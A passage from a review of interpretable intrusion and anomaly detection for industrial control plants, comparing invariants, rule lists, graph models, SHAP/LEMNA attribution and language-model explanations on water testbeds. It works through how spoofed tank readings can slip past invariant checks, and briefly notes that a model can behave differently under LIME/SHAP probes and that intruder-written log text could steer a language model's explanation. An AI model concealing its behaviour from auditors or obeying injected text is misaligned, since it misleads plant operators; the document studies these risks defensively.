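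Random forests have a similar problem. In *SHAP happens*, Loi, Canavese and colleagues (2025) trained one on traffic from connected devices. It had 144 trees with a depth of up to 20, so a single decision can involve up to 2,880 comparisons. A patient reader could follow any one tree, but the researchers used SHAP to explain the forest.

### Equations and invariants

The oldest interpretable approach is to check a plant's sensor readings against its physics. For a tank, the change in volume has to equal inflow minus outflow. A full physical model adds equations for every pump, valve and pipe and predicts all the readings from them. If a reading departs from its prediction, the engineer knows which equation failed. But someone has to measure the constants in those equations, and the constants change as equipment wears. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of anomaly detection,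 notes that the equations one such detector needs become intractable for WADI, a water-distribution testbed with 123 sensors and actuators.

An invariant can use a single equation and leave out the rest of the plant. For example, suppose a 50-cubic-metre tank has an inflow of 60 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 30. The tank gains half a cubic metre a minute, so its level should rise by one percentage point a minute. The engineers allow a mismatch of 0.5 points for measurement error. As before, the true level is 58% and the set point is 60%.

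| Over one minute | Normal | False level | False level and inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported inflow (m³ per hour) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Reported outflow (m³ per hour) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected change in level (points) | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Reported change in level (points) | +1.1 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Mismatch (points) | 0.1 | −9.0 | 0 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | No |

In the second case, the attacker replaces the level reading with 50%, as in the earlier example. The alarm can show the operator that the level apparently fell by eight points while more water was flowing in than out. Even an entry-level PLC can do this check in well under a millisecond, and the alarm needs no further explanation.

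In the third case, the attacker freezes the level reading at 58% and also reports an inflow equal to the outflow. These readings are consistent, so the invariant check does not detect the attack. The PLC keeps the pump running, and without a float switch the tank would overflow after 42 minutes. A second rule, that a running pump should deliver about 60 cubic metres an hour, would catch this attack unless the attacker also falsified the pump's status. Each additional rule may force the attacker to falsify more readings, but engineers must set another limit.

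A patient attacker can instead stay below the limit. Lowering the reported rise by 0.4 points a minute never triggers the alarm, but the error grows to 24 points over an hour. Adding up the mismatches over the hour would reveal the attack. A flow meter that reads 1% too high would add only 1.2 points in that time, so a limit on the total could be set between 1.2 and 24 points.

Rules must also allow for the plant's different operating modes. A limit wide enough for both filling and flushing may be too loose for either. *SAIN* (Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues) therefore ties invariants to the current state of the PLC, which makes detection more sensitive.

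### Finding the rules in data

Engineers usually write invariants when they design a plant. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, describe this work as costly and error-prone, and extract the rules from operating records instead. On two water testbeds, their much larger rule sets detected anomalies significantly better than the engineers' rules. The larger sets are therefore somewhat harder to read, although an operator has to read only the rule that was broken.

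*SRLR* (2025) aims for a short list of rules. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces the data, to recover how the controllers set the actuators. On SWaT it found 15 rules that held throughout the training data. If an actuator doesn't do what its rule predicts, the operator can see both the rule and the actual value. An engineer could compare the 15 rules with the original control program in a few days.

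Data-driven rules seem to work less well on larger systems. The review reports that one invariant-based method had an F1 of 0.886 on the SWaT testbed and 0.696 on the larger WADI testbed. Precision fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.89, while the share of attacks found fell from 82% to 57%. Something other than the rules' readability could explain the drop, because an opaque neural method in the same comparison lost 52% of its score between the two testbeds.

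### Trees, rule lists and the choice of labels

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of comparisons, and the path it takes is the justification. For the tank, the path might be "pump running, mismatch above 0.5 points, alarm". A rule list works similarly, but it checks its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies.

Ordinary algorithms often build trees that are larger than necessary. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the rule list with the smallest value of

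share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the examples to be worth including. A list of three rules with 5% errors scores 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, and a list of ten rules with 2% errors scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, so the algorithm selects the shorter list. In a plant where attacks make up far less than 1% of the data, this setting would favour a list that never raises an alarm, so engineers would have to give missed attacks more weight.

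Decision trees can score very well on network traffic. *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques* (Wang, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.68% accuracy for a single tree on a public dataset, yet still adds SHAP and LIME to explain it. Small differences in score can also mean large differences in false alarms. In Tolay's comparison, the single tree's F1 was close to the random forest's, but at one decision every 30 seconds the tree would raise 28 false alarms a day and the forest 7.

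Many rule-based methods need labels such as "low" or "high" instead of continuous readings, and they can miss an attack when the true and false readings get the same label. For example, if "medium" covers tank levels from 40 to 80%, the true 58% and the false 50% are both "medium". Labels five points wide would separate the two values. But three sensors with 20 labels each have 8,000 combinations, compared with 27 for three labels each, so the detector needs far more normal data to learn which combinations are harmless.

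Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at RWTH Aachen University, in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*. They wanted one model to cover both the network and the physical process, and used process mining, which learns the normal order of events. Early tests were promising, but the results depended on how they converted readings into labels. With quantiles, which put equal numbers of readings under each label, the detector was 77% accurate but found almost none of the attacks. Two clustering methods found 15 to 16% of them. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that one labelling method was best for accuracy, another for recall and a third for the combined measures. The team knew where the attacks were in its benchmark data, but a plant choosing its labels would not know this about its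 own data.

They also tried a large language model, which needs no such labels. Monitoring all of SWaT took more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they limited the model to one stage at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly in most stages, and nobody could tell why.

### Additive models and logic-based networks

An additive model computes a separate score for each input and adds them up:

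alarm score = score(level) + score(inflow) + score(outflow)

The terms are the explanation, so it requires no extra forward passes. One simple version stores a histogram of each sensor's normal readings and gives rare values a high score, for example the negative natural logarithm of their share of those readings. A level range that contains 20% of normal readings scores 1.6, and one that contains 0.1% scores 6.9.

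This version misses the false reading of 50% because 50% is an ordinary level for the tank. An additive model scores each reading separately, so it can't represent a conflict between them. If an engineer adds the mismatch from the invariant as a fourth input, its value of −9 gets a very high score, and the model catches the attack while remaining just as easy to read. As in Rudin's grid project, the improvement comes from someone who understands the data.

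Logic-based networks use gates such as AND, OR and NOT instead of ordinary neurons. During training the gates are soft, with values between 0 and 1, so the software can adjust them by gradients. It then fixes each one. The formula for an alarm might be "pump on AND inflow normal AND NOT level rising". A network of 3,000 gates would take about a millisecond on the mid-range PLC from the earlier table, but few people could follow a formula that long. The inputs also have to be yes-or-no statements, which again raises the problem of where to draw the boundaries. Comparisons of these networks with other detectors on plant data are hard to find.

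### Graphs that follow the plant's wiring

A graph model treats each sensor and actuator as a node and predicts its value from the nodes connected to it. With 51 nodes, there are 2,550 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If each node connects only to three physical neighbours, 153 remain. The model is then much smaller, and an alarm on the tank level comes with a short list of components that could be responsible.

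The Karlsruhe security research centre KASTEL and Carnegie Mellon University are developing a detector of this kind. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a sparse graph that the team trains only on existing physical connections. It reports detection comparable to leading methods, with fewer parameters, low latency and better resistance to evasion. The description gives no figures, so a buyer can't yet tell how closely the detector matches those methods.

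*Domain-Prior-Regularized Graph Modeling for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) goes further and learns neither the graph's structure nor the weights of its nodes. Domain knowledge determines which connections are allowed, and simple correlations set their strength. The paper argues that graphs built from correlations alone are noisy and make it hard to locate the anomaly. *Graph Optimization via Decoupled Edge Tuning for Efficient Industrial Anomaly Detection* argues, however, that graphs based on the plant's layout usually miss associations that are present in the data. Both could be right. A level sensor may share no pipe with a pump three stages away and still control it through a PLC, so the graph should at least include the control connections.

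A sparse graph is also only partly readable. People can check which components it connects, but if a neural network computes what passes along each connection, that calculation is still opaque. Birihanu and Lendák's detector, in *Explainable correlation-based anomaly detection for Industrial Control Systems*, similarly combines readable and opaque parts. It uses a standard statistical distribution to find unusual correlations between sensors, but it relies on a neural network to choose the time window and on SHAP to find the cause of an alarm.

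Learning the graph from data can be slow. In Blakely's tests, the three methods that learn causal graphs took longer to score data than any other detector with a valid timing. One of them failed to finish training on 20 channels within 30 minutes, while another took 50 seconds.

### Results on the same data

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT data, four of which are shown in the table. The histogram detector is additive and the most readable. Principal component analysis (PCA) learns which readings normally move together and uses the reconstruction error as its score. It is compact, but each component mixes many sensors. The two autoencoders are neural networks that compress the readings and reconstruct them.

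The false-alarm rates are approximate and calculated from the published scores. The sizes and times are estimates based on the published designs, using 0.3 microseconds per instruction for the mid-range PLC. They assume that the second half of the plain autoencoder mirrors the first.

| Detector | F1 | Attack moments missed | False-alarm rate | Size | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
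| Histograms | 0.771 | 34% | 0.7% | 2 KB | Under 0.1 ms |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.1% | Under 8 KB | Under 2.5 ms |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.6% | About 420 KB | About 60 ms |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | – | At least 1.2 MB | At least 5.5 s |

The histogram detector is faster and easier to interpret than the plain autoencoder, but it missed 34% of the attack moments, compared with the autoencoder's 20%, at a similar false-alarm rate. Part of this gap may be due to tuning, because Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and left the histograms at or near their default settings. The LSTM's score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it was measured on windows of 30 readings and a different split of the data.

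The ranking changed when attack data got into the training set by mistake. With 1% contamination, the LSTM's F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.44. The histogram detector's F1 never fell by more than 0.007, even with 10% contamination. A few attack readings hardly change the height of a histogram bar, whereas a flexible network can learn to treat them as normal. If operators aren't sure that their historian is free of data from past intrusions, the simpler model may be safer.

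Other comparisons are more favourable to simple methods. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) found that simple, comprehensible detectors could match complex ones on four industrial datasets. But the attacks in such datasets may be unusually obvious. Blakely tested a limit alarm, which, like MinMax, only checks whether a reading leaves its permitted range. It raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was 11% for the most severe disturbances and zero for the rest.

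In Blakely's results on the sodium loop, the classical methods far outperformed the neural ones. This supports simple models more than interpretable ones, because the classical methods included PCA, whose components are hard to interpret. Two detectors that look for broken relationships between sensors, as invariants do, did poorly. The better one caught at most 2% of the disturbed moments in eight of the nine attacks, although it had caught at least 84% in five of the seven attacks on the simulated chemical plant. In one of the eight sodium-loop attacks, the attacker shifted related readings together so that the physical relationships still held. The best classical method caught essentially all of the disturbed moments in that attack. A plant that relies on invariants should therefore also monitor whether its readings are at their usual levels.

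These results are for steady operation, which made up 96.4% of the labelled segments in the sodium loop's record. Blakely expects the order to reverse in plants that often start up, shut down or switch products, because a fixed definition of normal no longer fits and a flexible model can learn each operating mode, but the study didn't test this. Engineers could write separate rules for each mode, as with the state-dependent invariants, but the number of rules would grow with the number of modes.

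### What the rules cost in labour

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more effort to build and require expertise that many organisations lack, but argues that the consequences of a flawed model outweigh this in high-stakes settings. For a control system, the work includes choosing the rules, setting their limits, testing them in every operating mode and removing those that reflect only coincidences. If checking one rule takes two hours, the 15 rules for SWaT take 30 hours and a thousand rules take a working year. WADI has more than twice as many components as SWaT, so it has almost six times as many possible pairwise relationships.

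Opaque models need labour too. Someone has to collect clean training data, search for a good configuration and test the result, and Blakely notes that an operator has to retrain and requalify a model when it moves to another process. Readable rules may save the most time in maintenance. If the town replaces its pump with one that delivers 70 cubic metres an hour, the tank's volume invariant stays valid, and an engineer has to change one number in the pump rule. A neural detector would probably need weeks of new recordings before anyone could trust its alarms again.

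## Do explanations lead operators to the right cause?

Attribution methods usually rank the manipulated component high, but seldom first. In the broadest comparison on plant data, the top-ranked component was the right one in fewer than 40% of detected attacks. The result depended heavily on when the software computed the scores and on what the attacker had changed. Newer methods do better on some kinds of attack. It is much less clear whether these rankings help operators decide, because the best-known experiments tested students and online workers.

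### The 2024 comparison

Two earlier studies had suggested that ranking sensors by reconstruction error works well. Kravchik and Shabtai traced eight of ten attacks on the SWaT treatment plant to the right component, and Hwang and Lee traced two attacks on another system. Fung and colleagues point out that SWaT's data contain 32 attacks and nobody had checked the rest. They tested 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from the WADI water-distribution testbed and 89 from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a common benchmark based on a chemical plant. If an attack changed several components, they counted each component separately.

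The researchers trained five detectors. The autoregressive model predicts each reading from its own last ten values. PASAD learns the usual pattern of each signal and measures how far the signal deviates from it. The other three are neural networks that predict all the readings together from the last 50 time steps: a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM).

Fung and colleagues first tried eight attribution methods on an artificial problem. They took a normal stretch of data, treated the network's prediction as the truth so that the error was zero, and then altered one input. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA were best at finding the altered input and nearly always beat reconstruction error. More elaborate gradient methods, such as integrated gradients, did worse than plain saliency maps, perhaps because no single baseline represents normal operation well. The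 researchers then tested only the best three methods on the attack data.

To compare plants of different sizes, the researchers defined a measure called AvgRank. It is the manipulated component's position in the ranking, divided by the number of components and averaged over all attacks. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5. Suppose a method ranks the manipulated component 1st, 3rd and 32nd out of 51 in three attacks:

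AvgRank = (1/51 + 3/51 + 32/51) / 3 = 0.235

A method that always ranks the cause 12th also has an AvgRank of 0.235, but an operator who checks only the top five components would find it zero times instead of twice. AvgRank is therefore best read alongside the share of causes ranked in the top few places.

### What the operator would see when the alarm goes off

The table shows how well each detector's own error scores pointed to the manipulated component at the moment of detection.

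| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component first | In top 5 | In top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

An AvgRank of 0.141 to 0.187 corresponds to roughly seventh to tenth place among SWaT's 51 components. An operator who checked ten components would still miss the cause in about three of ten attacks. The autoregressive model and PASAD detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Both analyze each signal separately, so they tend to flag healthy components that are reacting to a false reading elsewhere in the plant.

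The methods that did best on the artificial test performed worse than this simple ranking. At the moment of detection, their AvgRank was between 0.19 and 0.26 for all three networks. They could find a single altered input when nothing else had changed, but other things also change in a real attack.

### Why timing matters

These networks read the last 50 seconds of data. If the tank alarm goes off five seconds into an attack, 45 of those seconds show normal operation, so the attribution method has little attack data to use. If it goes off after several minutes, the whole window covers the attack, but by then the PLC has kept the pump running and other readings have drifted too.

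One of the SWaT attacks shows the second problem. The attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which made the plant shut down a filtration sequence. The prediction error for AIT504 was too small to trigger the GRU detector, and the alarm went off more than 100 seconds later. By then, so many other readings had departed from their predictions that AIT504 no longer stood out.

Fung and colleagues therefore recomputed the attributions with a window that began exactly when the attack did. The ranges below cover the three neural networks. The last column gives the results for attacks that the detector missed altogether.

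| Method | AvgRank at detection | Window starts with attack | Same window, missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.141–0.187 | 0.146–0.177 | 0.334–0.379 |
| Saliency map | 0.221–0.257 | 0.150–0.192 | 0.178–0.186 |
| SHAP | 0.193–0.224 | 0.139–0.171 | 0.172–0.195 |
| LEMNA | 0.236–0.246 | 0.083–0.112 | 0.106–0.136 |

LEMNA improved most, from about twelfth place among 51 components to between fourth and sixth. It was also nearly as accurate for attacks the detector missed as for those it caught. An investigator who learns of an intrusion from another source can therefore use it on the readings in the historian, even if the detector raised no alarm.

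In practice, nobody knows the start time when the alarm goes off, but some of the gain may be available without it. For attacks detected at least 50 seconds after they started, LEMNA's AvgRank at detection was already 0.10 to 0.12. These are different attacks from the ones detected earlier, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that software should wait for the window to fill before computing a LEMNA explanation.

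### Which manipulations are hardest to trace

Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones for every method, which is unfortunate because operators can often spot large ones without help. The difficulty also varied with the type of component. The next table again uses windows that start with the attack.

| Manipulated component | Reconstruction error | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
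| Sensor | 0.152–0.162 | 0.149–0.181 | 0.084–0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.306–0.385 | 0.039–0.059 | 0.034 |
| On/off actuator | 0.330–0.361 | 0.275–0.333 | 0.248–0.291 |

On/off actuators are hard to identify as the cause because both of their values are normal. A valve that an attacker has forced open reports "open", as it does many times a day, and that value is wrong only given the state of the rest of the plant. The attribution methods also treat the valve's state as a continuous number, as in the earlier example of a pump that is half on. Fung and colleagues suggest that detectors should represent the values of these components as discrete states. Part of the difference may come from the plants, since valves in the simulated chemical plant can open partway and most valves in SWaT are either open or closed.

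Attacks on several components at once were also harder to attribute. LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.07 when the attacker changed one component and 0.25 for more than one.

### Combining the methods

Reconstruction error works best early and on sensors, while saliency maps and LEMNA improve with time and do better on actuators. Fung and colleagues combined all three, after scaling their scores to a common range:

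sensor: score = error + saliency + LEMNA

actuator: score = error + β × saliency + β × LEMNA

The factor β gives the model-based methods more weight for actuators. Suppose an attacker has switched on the tank's pump, and the three scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for the pump and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 for the level sensor. A plain sum gives the pump 0.8 and the level sensor 1.2, which wrongly directs the operator to the sensor. With β = 2.5 applied to the pump's two model-based scores, its total becomes 0.1 + 0.75 + 1.0 = 1.85 and it ranks first. If the attacker had targeted the level sensor and the scores were the same, this weighting would wrongly rank the pump first.

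The combination beat each of its parts at most time steps. It did best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after detection, when the window holds enough of the attack but side effects do not yet dominate it. The researchers chose these settings on the same attacks they used to evaluate the method, so results at another plant should be somewhat worse. This delay is tolerable for most advisory alarms and leaves a gateway plenty of time for the computation.

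### What practitioners thought of imperfect lists

Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners to rate how useful such lists would be, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The practitioners saw a sample output for a SWaT attack and rated versions of it that differed in how many of 34 components they listed and how often the list would omit the manipulated one. The table gives the average rating, followed by the omission rate.

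| Components listed | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 components, which can't omit anything, got a rating of 2.43. The high error rates roughly match those of reconstruction error on SWaT, and the medium ones match those of the combined method. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would find their best method moderately useful. That is true only of the list of 20, which covers more than half of the plant's components in the example. Shorter lists got ratings between "slightly" and "moderately" useful.

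Seven participants are too few to settle the question, since raising one person's rating by a point would have moved the average by 0.14. Most were security engineers and managers, and the one whose work was closest to a control room supervised operators of unmanned vehicles. Nobody had to diagnose anything, so the ratings show what people expect to find useful. The comments are still informative. Three participants complained about false alarms, which one called "wild goose chases", and two said that organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with high error rates.

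A later study also supports the demand for help with diagnosis. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggle to diagnose alarms and have little trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend interactive pilot projects, in which plant staff can see how a model behaves before they rely on it.

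### Methods that look at combinations

Several newer methods try to account for the way components influence each other. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, use a factorization machine, a type of formula originally developed for recommendation systems. Like LIME, it imitates the detector near one input, but it has a term for each pair of components as well as for each component:

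output = constant + sum of (weight × value) + sum over pairs of (interaction × value × value)

In the earlier example, the level sensor added 0.40 to the alarm score, the pump added 0.10, and the two together added another 0.30. The formula 0.10 + 0.40 L + 0.10 P + 0.30 L × P reproduces all four cases exactly, where L (the sensor) and P (the pump) are 1 when present and 0 when absent. A plant with 51 components has 1,275 pairs, too many to estimate separately from a few noisy samples. The method therefore gives each component ten numbers and calculates each pair's interaction from them, which takes only 510 numbers.

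The table compares the version that gives more weight to interactions with two older methods, using an LSTM detector.

| | Factorization machine | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, all detected attacks: AvgRank | 0.338 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| SWaT, attacks on several components: AvgRank | 0.155 | 0.189 | 0.201 |
| SWaT, attacks on several components: right one first | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| WADI, attacks on one component: AvgRank | 0.122 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
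| WADI, attacks on one component: right one first | 56% | 71% | 70% |

The new method helps with attacks on several components, which LEMNA handles badly. But the detector caught only eight such attacks on SWaT, and over all SWaT attacks the new method did worse than both alternatives. An operator doesn't know in advance how many components an attacker has changed, so it would be reasonable to show the interaction scores alongside another ranking, but not in place of it.

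SHAP can create impossible plant states when it fills in absent inputs. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. To score the tank level, the software looks for normal moments when all the other readings were similar, with the pump running and the same inflow. It then puts the level readings from those moments into the current data and measures how far the alarm score falls. With 51 components and 20 similar moments for each, this takes 1,020 forward passes, about half as many as Kernel SHAP needs with one background example. The comparison could fail if the attacker has changed the other readings too, because the software would then look for the wrong moments.

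Mishra and colleagues report identifying root causes more accurately than earlier methods on SWaT and a second public dataset. They also measure whether the right answer appears early and stays on the list, which AvgRank does not measure. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, and the right sensor first reaches the top three after two minutes and is there for five minutes in total. The list scores 0.8 for earliness and 0.5 for persistence, and the harmonic mean of the two gives a combined score of 0.62. A list that keeps changing would get a low score, and an operator would have good reason to distrust it.

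*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) has the most striking results. Its method learns an "energy" for each state of the plant, which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for unusual ones, and scores each component by how much it affects that energy. It doesn't have to work out which components drive which others, which is hard in a plant with many feedback loops. The paper reports that on SWaT the method identified root causes almost perfectly, while the competing methods scored close to zero. However, the main competitor was GNNExplainer, which explains the predictions of a graph neural network and was not designed to find faults in a physical system. A comparison with LEMNA or reconstruction error on all of SWaT's attacks would be more informative.

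*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) looks for disrupted influences between sensors rather than for anomalous sensors. The framework has not yet been validated on real industrial systems.

### When the true cause never reaches the list

A better ranking is of no use if the cause isn't among the candidates. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, therefore measure two things separately: how often the true cause gets onto a shortlist, and how highly it then ranks. For example, if half of all causes reach the shortlist and 60% of those come first:

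share of causes ranked first = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

Even a perfect ranking method couldn't raise this above 0.50.

In tests on industrial data from SWaT, WADI and a building's ventilation system, a shortlist of the 15 components whose readings deviated most contained the true cause in only 35 to 64% of cases. On data from cloud software, the figure was 98 to 100%, because the faults in those tests drive up the faulty service's own readings. Good results on cloud software are therefore weak evidence that a method will find the true cause in a plant.

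A plant's control loop can hide the cause. Suppose an attacker makes a tank's level sensor read five points too low. The PLC runs the pump until the reported level reaches 60%, so the false reading soon looks normal. The real level is then 65%, and the visible anomaly is the pump's longer run. Muhammad and colleagues found that the effects can stand out more than the cause even in a window that starts at the true onset. This fits the results of Fung and colleagues, whose ranking by reconstruction error hardly improved when they used the correct start time.

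When Muhammad and colleagues also took into account which readings changed earliest and which components switched state, the shortlists contained 63 to 67% of the causes. Methods based on learned causal graphs never clearly beat the best statistical method on the industrial data, even when they learned from several days of normal operation.

A large language model then ranked the shortlisted components using the evidence for each. The whole procedure put the right cause first at least as often as the best older method on every dataset, and up to 12 percentage points more often. When the researchers guaranteed that the cause was on the shortlist and added a short description of the system, the lead was 7 to 18 points. A plant's engineers could write such a description in far less time than a full set of rules.

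### Explanations in plain language

Language models can also turn scores into sentences, but a fluent sentence may name the wrong cause. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, measured this on 260 simulated incidents in a tank and a heated vessel. The task was to decide whether an unusual reading came from a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted in transit. This differs from identifying which component an attacker has manipulated.

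Simple statistical detectors gave the right answer in 90% of the incidents. Four language models that were given the detectors' evidence, but not their conclusions, were right in 47 to 59%. With only the raw readings, they were right in 5 to 41%, and two of them named the instrument as the cause almost every time. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card. Klymenko didn't test the larger models that companies offer online. Those may do much better, but many plants would not let a control network connect to one.

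Klymenko therefore leaves the decision to the detectors and uses the model only to word the explanation. Software checks each explanation against six rules before the operator sees it. Among other things, the text must name the cause the detectors chose, every number must appear in the evidence, and the recommended check must suit the cause. If the text breaks a rule or the model doesn't respond, the operator gets a standard text instead. In tests with a failing model server, this fallback took at most 10.3 seconds.

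The models followed the rules in 1,296 of 1,300 cases, but the rules can't ensure that a text is right or useful. Klymenko, who built the system, was the only person to rate the accepted explanations, and found 46 of a sample of 50 faithful to the evidence. The largest model quoted a measurement in 65% of its texts, compared with 14% for the smallest, but took 15 seconds to answer instead of a quarter of a second. In the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, every accepted explanation presented the wrong cause, as the rules required. This kind of gate keeps the model from adding its own errors about the cause, but the detectors' errors still reach operators in well-written explanations.

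Other designs tie the text to rules that the operator can check. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), the model receives a numbered list of the process rules that the readings broke, and it must cite the numbers it relies on. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the model descriptions of how each sensor normally behaves in each state of the related actuators. In one SWaT attack, the attacker forced an inlet valve open until a tank overflowed. The model named that valve and a pump as the main suspected causes, although the reading under examination was the tank level. This is encouraging because attributions often miss components like the valve, but Woo and colleagues show only this one diagnosis and don't report how often the system is right. When the system's rules give no clear answer, the language model also decides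 whether to raise an alarm, which gives it more influence than Klymenko would allow.

*SmartBench* (2026) tested how well language models explain abnormal states of household devices, with another model grading the answers. Most models gave a reasonable explanation for fewer than 70% of the anomalies, and they did noticeably worse when an anomaly depended on its context. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and a plant differs from a home, but most attacks on an industrial process are also anomalies that depend on context.

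### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Communications of the ACM quotes Neetesh Saxena of Cardiff University as saying that explainable AI improves the accuracy and efficiency of operators' decisions. Saxena was commenting on a University of Bristol project that applied four explanation methods to SWaT. But the article's figures are for detection, where two detectors together caught 40 of 41 attacks. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give people the same decisions with and without explanations.

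*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with a model's advice. Online workers judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The model's advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In a plant where the top-ranked component is wrong in most attacks, this over-reliance would often lead operators to the wrong component.

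People can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is readable. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see the formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. For a control room, this suggests showing only the rule that was broken and the readings that broke it.

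None of these participants resembled plant operators, who have years of training, know their equipment and can be responsible for people's lives. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a task closer to an operator's, in which students watched gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid didn't report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. The aid gave recommendations without explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations would reduce these errors.

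Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they are easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), online participants solved mazes with an AI's help. They relied less on its wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze themselves. By that standard, "the level fell by eight points while more water was flowing in than out" is a good explanation, because an operator can compare it with a gauge in seconds. An operator given a list of 20 attribution scores can only check the equipment itself.

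Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs meant to do this, for example by asking participants for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A plant could ask operators to name a suspected cause before the software shows its list. This seems sensible in training and for incidents that develop slowly, but less so when a tank is about to overflow.

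### Explanations under attack

An attacker who wants to delay the response has a reason to mislead the explanation as well as the detector. Fung and colleagues compared ordinary manipulations with stealthier ones on the simulated chemical plant. The detectors took at least three times as long on average to detect the stealthier ones, and every attribution method became less accurate. Reconstruction error was the most accurate method on the stealthier manipulations, with an AvgRank that stayed below 0.16, while the other methods rose to 0.34 or more. The comparison covers only five sensors, but its results are a good reason to keep showing operators the simple reconstruction-error ranking alongside any more elaborate explanation.

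The model's supplier can also make explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model can behave one way on real data and another way on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so that the explanation hides what the model relies on. A buyer who suspects this should test the model on realistic altered data from its own plant, not only on inputs that an explanation library generates.

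Detailed explanations also reveal information about the model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that someone who sees gradients can copy a model with far fewer queries than someone who sees only its outputs. Such a copy is as useful to an intruder as one stolen from a gateway. Operators rarely need exact scores, so the screen can show a ranking and the supporting readings, while the full scores stay in a protected store for investigators. The plant should also restrict who can request explanations for inputs they choose, and log those requests.

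If a language model writes the explanation and reads free text such as device names or log messages, an intruder who can write that text may be able to influence the explanation. Passing the model only checked numbers and rule identifiers removes most of this risk. With any explanation method, the software should compute the explanation from a copy of the readings that the attacker can't alter later. Operators should check a suspected component against an instrument that doesn't share its data path, such as a local gauge, and should not dismiss an alarm only because the explanation names a harmless cause.

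## What does the law require operators and suppliers to explain?

Hardly any law requires plant operators to explain individual alarms. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the most detailed rules for infrastructure. From December 2027, it will require suppliers of some systems to provide logs, instructions for interpreting the output and a way for people to intervene. EU data protection law already gives the clearest right to an explanation to people subject to important automated decisions, such as an employee flagged by a security tool. Such tools usually run on office servers, which can produce explanations with little loss of efficiency.

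### When AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk

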